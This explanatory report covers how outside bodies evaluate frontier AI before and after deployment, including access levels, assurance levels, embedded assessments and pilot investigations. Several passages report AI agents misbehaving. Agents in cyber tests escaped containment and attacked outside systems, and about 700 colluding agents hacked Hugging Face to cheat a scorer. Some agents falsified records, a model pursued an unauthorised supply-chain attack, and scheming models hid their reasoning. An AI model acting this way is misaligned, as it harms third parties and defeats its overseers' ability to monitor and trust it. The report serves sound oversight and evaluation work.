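# Evaluating AI systems before deployment: whether a government or third-party body of machine-learning experts could do it, and how to set one up in advance

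## What it means to evaluate an AI system before deployment

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model and its safeguards before anyone puts the model to use. The companies that build the most capable models do much of this testing themselves. Since 2022, a few outside bodies have also done it, including government institutes in Britain and the United States and METR, an American non-profit that also reviews how the companies manage risk. One AI policy proposal is to give this work to a standing body, inside government or independent of it, staffed by people who could do machine-learning research themselves, and to have it running before a model makes it indispensable.

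### Models, deployment and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than by the computing power or money that went into a model, because capability is more closely linked to risk. The developer, or lab, is the company that trains such a model. The paper also counts a firm as a developer if it greatly extends an existing model through further training or new tools, but not if it only builds products on someone else's model.

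Deployment means putting a model to use, whether externally, by releasing it to customers, or internally, within the company that developed it. Staff there may use a new model to write code or run experiments well before any customer sees it. The model can do harm at that stage too, for instance if someone steals it or if it misbehaves on the company's systems, and a test timed to the public launch comes too late to prevent this. The British government's testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

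A model's safeguards are trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and limits on who gets access. Testers want to know both what the model can do without these safeguards and how much effort it takes to get past them.

From here on, "evaluator" means any body outside the developer that does such testing. An audit covers more than testing. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, from verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power was used in training. Their auditors do both, with access to non-public information, and examine the company as well as the model, including how the company protects its files and how it decides that a model is safe enough. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department,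 set a lower minimum in *AI System Evaluations* (2024), which says an audit should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about performance and limitations, and its governance controls.

To test a model's hacking ability, for example, an evaluator builds a small network of computers with weaknesses in it, gives the model the tools a human attacker would have, tells it to reach a protected file, and records how far it gets over many attempts. If the model finishes an attack that would take a skilled professional days, the developer has a reason to restrict access to it or monitor its use more closely. Realism makes such a test more informative but also riskier. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had given AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match an attacker's equipment, and that in a small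 number of runs they had acted against real people and systems outside the task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

Other tests measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from having the model. In the simplest design, one group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the evaluator compares the results. The methods are still being developed. NIST, the US standards agency, has draft guidance on uplift evaluation open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

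### Why an outsider should check

The developer knows more about its model than anyone else because its staff chose the training data, saw failures as they appeared, and used the model long before any outsider. An outside evaluator starts out knowing less and usually doesn't catch up. If only knowledge mattered, it would make sense to leave the testing to the developer.

The company has a conflict of interest. It gains money and market position by releasing the model, and loses both by waiting while a rival releases, but it does not bear all of the harm. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss, and the developer bears only as much of it as the courts or its customers later impose. The company will therefore tend to accept more risk than outsiders would, even if everyone who works there is honest. Brundage and colleagues describe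 the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can keep its date. They add that even without a commercial motive, people in a close-knit team stop voicing doubts they think their colleagues don't share.

Outsiders can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, because both can make the same reassuring claims. The careless one spends less to make them, so the market may end up punishing care. Publishing more would help only so far, because a full account of how a safeguard works also shows people how to defeat it, and much of the remaining material is trade secrets or raw results that take an expert to read. An evaluator with access to the private material and the expertise to understand it could report a conclusion that others can use. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026),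 says people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith".

According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government bodies found safety problems in pre-deployment tests that developers then fixed before release. This is the most direct evidence for outside testing, but it comes from cases in which the developer had let the testers in and chose to act on what they found. Several of the co-authors also work for organisations that do such testing, including METR. These cases show that outside experts can add something to a willing company's own work, but they provide little evidence about what testing would achieve with an unwilling company.

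The objections predate the practice, and NTIA collected many of them when it asked for public comment on AI accountability. Business groups told it that there were no accepted standards to audit against, that self-assessment should suffice, and that outside audits would burden small firms most; the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the price at hundreds of thousands of dollars. For a frontier developer, that sum is trivial compared with the cost of training a model. The complaint about standards is stronger, and the state of the uplift guidance suggests that it still applies. Other commenters worried about "audit-washing", in which a company passes an undemanding audit and then advertises the result. That seems the most serious objection, because a weak check can leave the public worse informed than no check. NTIA itself supported outside scrutiny. In *Required Evaluations* (2024),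 it judged the costs manageable and argued that requirements, where the risk warrants them, provide a check on false claims.

### From proposals to working evaluators

The idea of an expert public body for AI grew out of complaints, around 2010, that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. The US road-safety agency found a mechanical fault, pedals that caught on floor mats, but it lacked the staff to determine whether the software was also to blame, so it asked NASA. NASA's engineers cleared the software in February 2011. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, written by the University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo and published by the Brookings Institution in 2014, opens with this episode. Calo argued that a government can't borrow NASA's engineers every time it doesn't understand a machine. He proposed a small commission of engineers and experts in law and policy to advise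 other agencies, legislators and courts. He did not want it to have enforcement powers, and thought creating a full enforcement body at that stage was "deeply inadvisable".

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed that AI specialists in an independent agency certify systems as safe. A developer would test its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules, then give the agency the complete source code, the test results and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would then run its own tests in-house, and could certify the system for some settings but not others. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face stricter liability. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified one would be liable without proof of fault, and a victim could recover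 the full damages from any of them. Scherer also saw a weakness that is still relevant: an agency that hires experts on the current generation of AI may not have the expertise to judge the next.

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, proposed in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016) that some algorithms be banned from sale until approved. He modelled this on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. In the full law-review article, published in 2017, Tutt argued that approval was needed because buyers could not judge these algorithms, victims would struggle to trace a harm to the person responsible, and a failure in a car or a power grid could be grave and immediate. His sample standard for self-driving cars required 95 per cent statistical confidence that they would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle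 miles, a figure he took from American road statistics for 2012.

That number shows how much has changed since then. A self-driving car has one intended use, and evaluators can compare it with decades of human driving. A frontier model has no single intended use, and many of the harms that worry people most have no accident record. Evaluators now have to infer what might happen in the world from what a model can do in a test. The AI Now Institute also questioned the analogy, cautioning in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* that such a regime could decay into "check-box certification" and give industry an opening to capture its regulator.

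*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gives measuring AI priority over deciding what to permit. Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge and Jack Clark at the developer Anthropic. They urged governments to track AI capabilities and their effects continuously, starting with small pilot projects, and to keep the core of the work in public hands even where they hired outside researchers for parts of it. That would train officials who understood the technology and make governments less dependent on third parties. They predicted that if governments did not act, private money would fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Their plan involved far less access than evaluators have now, since a footnote specified that governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, with no privileged access to companies. Evaluators now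 routinely test models that no customer has seen, which gives them a chance to influence a release but also makes them depend on the developer's consent.

The first working evaluators appeared within two years. ARC Evals began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, and examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. It became an independent organisation, METR, in late 2023. By then, the Alignment Research Center had suggested to NTIA that lawmakers might need to require developers to measure dangerous capabilities before training or deploying a model far beyond existing ones. The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023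 and placed it within NIST. This became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that a presidential order gave AI a new official name in September 2026, and the center has since been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Testing by agreement

Something closer to Tutt's agency briefly seemed possible in 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* records that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed him within days. Congress has not created such an agency.

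As of December 2026, AI systems are tested regularly, but mostly by voluntary agreement. CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. That framework is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), as is the self-regulation framework that technology executives signed at the end of September. NIST describes CAISSI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an inspectorate. The AI Security Institute wrote in October that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, but hopes the practices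 it helps develop could later inform formal standards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 relies mainly on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in implementing it to matter well beyond California.

Voluntary agreements gave evaluators access years before any legislature would have, and they let both sides change the tests as models change. But a developer that agrees to one test can decline the next or allow less time for it. Brundage and colleagues point out that when only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the burden and the public stays exposed to risks from the rest.

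### Three questions in one

A body of machine-learning experts could usefully evaluate AI systems before deployment only if anyone can evaluate them reliably. An evaluator needs access, time and tests that find what matters, and it is far from certain that it would have such tests. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that threat modelling is at an early stage.

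Even if AI systems can be evaluated before deployment, people who have studied the question disagree about who should do it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to be responsible for the core of the work. Brundage and colleagues want a market of for-profit and non-profit private auditors, partly so that evaluation doesn't depend entirely on the government's expertise and speed. Both expect some mix of government and private evaluation, but they differ on which side should have access to the systems, the staff and the final decision.

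The remaining question is when to build the body. Tutt noted that the United States created the FDA and expanded its powers only after several tragedies had shown the need. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments be able to track AI capabilities before developers build systems that are catastrophically dangerous or can automate AI research. Without that ability, according to the paper, a company could train and release a dangerous model that no official knew existed. Hiring researchers, securing computers and winning developers' trust all take time, which is a reason to start early. Scherer's worry is a reason to wait, since a body designed around this year's models may not understand the ones it eventually has to judge.

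## Deciding what to check and getting the access it takes

A new evaluator first has to decide what it will examine. It could test what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, whether it pursues the aims its developer intended (its alignment), or how the developer as a whole manages risk. Each requires a different kind of access from the developer, and an evaluator without the access it needs will end up repeating the developer's own account.

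*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts terms from software testing to describe how much access an evaluator has. Black-box access lets an evaluator send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The paper adds a category of its own, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and uses the model, including code, training data, documents and internal test results. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer.

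### What each check requires

Black-box access is most useful for testing dangerous capabilities. If a model completes a realistic cyberattack in a test, the evaluator can conclude that it is able to carry out cyberattacks without examining its internals. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may have refused, so the evaluator needs a version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", to tell unwillingness from inability. The ability may also be dormant. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few examples restored them. An evaluator can't rule this out without training the model, which matters most if the developer publishes the weights, lets customers train the model, or has the weights stolen.

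To check safeguards, an evaluator needs to be able to switch off each layer in turn. Through the public interface it can see that a dangerous request failed, but not whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the exchange. An attacker who gets past a filter may face no other safeguard. White-box access helps further, because a tester who can see the model's internals can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones. They therefore think white-box testing is worthwhile even for a model the public can reach only through an interface. They also acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand, who need only black-box access, are among the most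 effective attackers of language models.

Alignment is the hardest of the four to judge from outputs, because it depends on how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. To rule this out with black-box access, the evaluator can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. White-box access would let the evaluator search the model's internal representations for any trace of the user's politics, and finding none would be much stronger evidence. They acknowledged that such methods were imperfect at the time.

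Evaluators who examine only the finished model may also miss scheming, which means covertly pursuing a different goal while appearing to follow instructions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that scheming can increase during training and then become hidden, because the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocuously. To catch this, evaluators need versions saved partway through training, the model's written reasoning, and a sample of the tasks on which the developer trained it.

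Examining the whole organisation takes the most access. Brundage and colleagues list several ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. The auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public product may be well defended while the model's weights are poorly protected, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards. An auditor could find these problems only through logs, records of computing use, incident reports, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

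*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum any audit should include. Documents describe what a developer meant to build or says it built, while outputs are direct evidence about the system itself. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position that such tests are not enough on their own. An evaluator that only reads the company's files, or only runs the model, therefore has a serious gap. Casper and colleagues add that evaluators should always publish what access they had, because readers can't otherwise tell how much a clean result means.

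### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues turned this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, favorable or not. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on trust in the company.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
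| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
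| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine anything; extensive continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by independent teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

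In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggested, for example, that "most advanced" might mean a company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the previous year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two levels.

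The first two levels are designed to catch mistakes and negligence, and an auditor at either level would probably miss a company that was lying. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and the conclusion goes out of date quickly. That allows the audit-washing that commenters warned NTIA about. Publishing the level with every result would help, but only if customers and officials know that "limited assurance" does not rule out undisclosed models.

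Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult at best with present methods, and AAL-4 infeasible. The main difficulty is that an auditor who wants to rule out deception has to know that there is nothing else to see, and some of the most consequential acts leave little trace, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One proposed remedy is compute accounting, which tracks what all of a company's chips were doing so that no large training run can go unnoticed. Another is to pay whistleblowers.

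The information that would reassure an inspector is often what a company or country most needs to protect, a problem familiar from arms control. Cryptography may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about its system is true without revealing anything else, but these proofs currently take too much computing power to be practical at scale. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested a related method, which runs an evaluation inside protected hardware that neither side can look into, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The remaining difficulty is keeping a conclusion valid while the company changes its systems, sometimes several times a week. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, and they marked both dates as uncertain.

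### When the public release is too late

Tests timed to a public launch are better at catching misuse by customers than the dangers of internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues point out that the agents a developer uses internally may have fewer restrictions than the public product and may be able to reach model weights, safety tests and the systems that start training runs. Some models never go on sale, so a review that begins when a company announces a product will miss them.

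The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, showed that this was a practical problem. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had been given accidentally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

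Roughly 95 per cent of these agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no evaluation tied to a product launch would have covered it. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of that model on 26 June, less than two weeks earlier. But for the hacking tests, OpenAI had turned off the filters that guard the public version against cyber misuse. METR thought it likely that those filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. An evaluator could therefore have tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters on, as customers would use it, and learned little about how it would behave inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI also did not run its monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests.

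Other companies have had problems like OpenAI's. Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which a faulty set-up let models undergoing cybersecurity tests reach the internet, and they got into other organisations' systems. A Meta model did something similar. The AI Security Institute's trouble in August shows that outside evaluators can make similar mistakes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more such incidents as agents become more capable.

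Outsiders can examine internal use without waiting for a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies answered a detailed questionnaire and gave non-public information to METR, which did not need their approval to publish. But the answers to a questionnaire depend on what the company knows about itself and is willing to write down, so an evaluator who wants to check them has to inspect the company directly.

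### Putting evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Regulators in other industries have long used similar arrangements. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and the main federal bank supervisor keeps a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, described in September 2026 how this could work for AI. Several of them, including Casper, also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, so these sources' broad agreement is less independent than it looks.

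Their design consists of answers to seven questions, starting with what to examine. They recommend beginning with three aspects of internal AI use: whether the company's monitoring would detect harmful behaviour by its agents and alert a human in time, whether the restrictions on those agents hold, and whether models stay aligned through training and use. As far as they know, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of the restrictions. They want evaluators to combine access to live systems, conversations with staff and internal records, so that they can check each against the others. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refuses a request should have to explain why.

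The next two questions are how long evaluators should stay and when they should come. A fixed visit is easy to plan but may end before the evaluators understand what they are looking at. A review that continues until the questions are answered avoids this, but still leaves a gap before the next review. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with special investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews plus extra ones after major changes. They are less keen on unannounced visits, which let evaluators see the company on an ordinary day but are hard to organise when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. One risk of a permanent presence is that evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may adopt their views, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' co-workers outside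 the company periodically review their findings.

The developer and the evaluators should agree in advance on access, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and legal protection. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including the evidence for their findings. The developer could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing conclusions, and the evaluators would say whether the deletions mattered. Findings should go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones should go to the board. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to report to government when the company's own channels fail, but they expect this to be hard to establish while participation is voluntary.

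Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting an external team with "ongoing access", desks in its offices and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman has promised that OpenAI will give independent evaluators employee-like access. No frontier developer had offered nearly this much access before 2026. The value of these commitments will depend on the contracts, and the two assessments done so far show which terms matter.

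### The two pilots

The first took place at Anthropic, where one METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the company uses to watch and restrict its internal agents (METR, *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR published its account in March. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6.

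METR described one of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for embedding testers, since a remote one would probably not have known where to look. Anthropic fixed another weakness, a gap in monitoring coverage, within 24 hours. But one person could examine only some of the systems in three weeks. METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, or any procedure in case Anthropic declined to fix what Rein found.

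The second pilot followed the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026, instead of the two they had planned. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned in their first draft how it had assembled the data, and again after they noted in their second that the data were incomplete. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Each visit led them to expand and revise the report considerably, which suggests that a two-day investigation would have given a much poorer account.

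OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how effective the company's safeguards were, how far the break-in extended and how the company planned to prevent another. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which METR had said in July that an investigation of this kind should cover. The investigators could not query the research model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, including for its own researchers. They could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves.

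Many of the records also ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, though METR took no payment. The reading agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to describe the behaviour of the agents under investigation too charitably. They were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR said it had not noticed them lying, but was not confident that it would have. The records themselves lacked a little under a tenth of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them.

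OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that the risk of a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgement calls while drafting, but it stood by its findings. An evaluator that depends on invitations will always have this problem, however honest its staff are. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day. METR had not seen that account in advance and did not try to confirm its claims.

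Neither pilot fits neatly on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because evaluators saw more of a company's inner workings than an AAL-1 audit would normally allow, but for less time and across a much narrower area than AAL-2 requires. The pilots show that embedding evaluators in a company is practical and finds things remote testing would miss. But a company could still choose the subject, the dates and the data, and a founder who wants to offer more than these pilots did would need to settle those points before the first visit.

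### Secrets and lawsuits

Developers worry that an embedded evaluator may carry away their trade secrets, since someone working in the building will overhear conversations and see things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues propose copying safeguards that banks, nuclear sites and patent lawyers already use. Evaluators would work away from unrelated teams, on company laptops that record what they open, and someone would check any material before it leaves. A waiting period before they can work for a competitor would reduce the risk further. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly recruit from one another, so a developer's own employees may be the greater danger. They are less certain that a company could enforce such rules on visitors as effectively as on staff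 without outside law.

Some white-box work can also be done remotely. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an evaluator analyze a model's internals without being able to copy them. In another arrangement, the evaluator develops tests on a mock version, and the developer runs them on the real model. But with remote access, an attacker who steals the evaluator's credentials gets the same view of the model, which is why Charnock and colleagues consider deep access safer on site. On the whole, the worry about secrets supports controlling how evaluators work far more than it supports keeping them out.

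The legal worry is harder to resolve, because whatever an evaluator writes down may end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over a security consultant's report on the incident. A developer that invites evaluators in therefore creates evidence that a more secretive rival doesn't have. The proposed contracts would require evaluators to warn the developer of any legal demand for their records and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. The developer could also correct factual errors before publication and publish a reply. Evaluators need protection as well, and the usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues support this if it is conditional on good practice and leaves at least one of the developer and the auditor liable for harm.

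Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings came out. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that outsiders most need to see, and they leave it out of their final recommendations. They conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment. That seems right, because people have little reason to trust an assessment that could never embarrass its subject. Still, no contract can remove the disadvantage to companies that volunteer, and only a requirement that applied to every frontier developer would.

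### Harms that appear only in use

Embedded evaluators would still look mainly at the developer, and many of the harms people report from AI happen elsewhere. After the White House announced that it meant to test frontier models before release, the research institute Data & Society objected to relying on a "single point of intervention, in a lab environment". *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* calls for checks throughout development and use. In support, it cites the government's own testers at CAISI, as the centre was then called, who had recently described monitoring after release as crucial to the confident, widespread adoption of AI. Data & Society also complained that a proposed working group on oversight reportedly had seats for government and industry but none for independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates or the communities affected.

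The criticism is strongest for harms that build up over time or depend on who is using the system. A person may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over months, and no test in the weeks before release can reproduce that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk, one of which includes such harms and encouragement of self-harm. The Californian and New York laws on frontier AI leave that category out. Even these four categories exclude slower changes, such as the loss of skills or the transformation of the economy, which an audit of one company could hardly measure. Models can also influence users in ways that show up only across very many conversations, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite.

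For other dangers, waiting for evidence from use would be a mistake. If a model gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the first clear evidence may be an attack, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back. Data & Society's argument therefore counts much more against relying on a pre-release test alone than against having one.

A new evaluator could keep working after a model's release if its agreements gave it incident reports, notice of significant changes, and a way to study patterns in how people use the model. Charnock and colleagues describe one method in which AI models grade large numbers of conversations while humans read a small sample. This would give the evaluator access to users' private conversations, which pre-release tests don't involve, so it would need privacy rules as well as protections for trade secrets. Brundage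 and colleagues also propose that each audit result list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and that it lapse or be reviewed when those conditions change. An evaluator that can't get any of this should state publicly that it does not cover harms arising in use, so that officials know someone else must cover them.

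## Running an evaluation in the weeks before release

An evaluator that isn't embedded in the company usually gets a nearly finished model, login details and a launch date. The AI Security Institute (AISI) worked this way in spring 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking ability and also tested the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported the results in the model's system card, the document describing a new model's tests and safeguards. The case shows most of what an evaluation involves, including a step that went wrong. Suppose a new evaluator had 30 days to do the same.

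### Before the model arrives

An evaluator has to pick a harm and specify who would cause it, with what resources, and which part of the job the model would make easier, because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. AISI's main conclusion about GPT-5.5, for example, concerned attacks on small company networks with weak security, by someone who had already got in. Evaluators can also base scenarios on incidents. During AISI's testing, Claude Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) that nobody had authorised. By the end of September, AISI had a new evaluation for such attacks, using simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models.

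The evaluator should also decide in advance which results would be worrying, because a launch date puts pressure on everyone to explain bad ones away. This is difficult when the threshold is a description rather than a score. OpenAI counts a model as highly capable at AI self-improvement if it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. In one test, the model has to diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 per cent, and OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that the model was below the threshold. Someone had to judge what a mid-career engineer would score. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to set such criteria themselves, not just apply the company's.

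Next, the evaluator needs tasks. It can borrow some, since AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, along with dozens of ready-made evaluations. Borrowed tasks save months and make scores comparable, but a model may have seen public ones during training. Private tasks avoid this problem, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform grades models on exclusive data. But private tasks take a lot of work to build. One of AISI's "cyber ranges", or practice networks, simulates a company's systems and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI filled it with weaknesses common in real systems, such as unpatched software and reused passwords, and estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to get through it. An evaluator should run its tasks on older models first, so that it knows what an ordinary score is.

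The test environment needs checking too. Anthropic has now found a fourth incident besides the three described earlier, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) traces all four to evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. An evaluator that buys or borrows an environment should therefore try to reach outside systems from within it before running a model there.

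When the model arrives, the evaluator needs at least two versions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) representative of the one it would launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests. The evaluator should spend the first day or two confirming that these versions, and the filters around them, are what the developer promised, because skipping this check can waste the rest of the month.

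### Getting the best out of the model

A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or it may have lacked a tool, a clear instruction or enough time. To rule out these other explanations, evaluators try different instructions, give the model the software a human attacker would use, allow repeated attempts and raise the limit on how much text it can produce while working. This process is called elicitation. If elicitation is weak, they will underestimate what the model can do, which is dangerous because attackers will have months after the release to find what they missed.

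GPT-5.5's results show how much difference the number of attempts makes. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, the model succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and it solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks at least once when given five attempts at each. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether an attacker gets a single chance or can fail several times without anyone noticing.

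AISI also capped each attempt at 50 million tokens on these tasks and 100 million on the ranges. Performance was still improving at both limits, so the scores are a minimum. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI found that raising such caps changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to be advancing. A report is therefore hard to interpret if it leaves out the cap.

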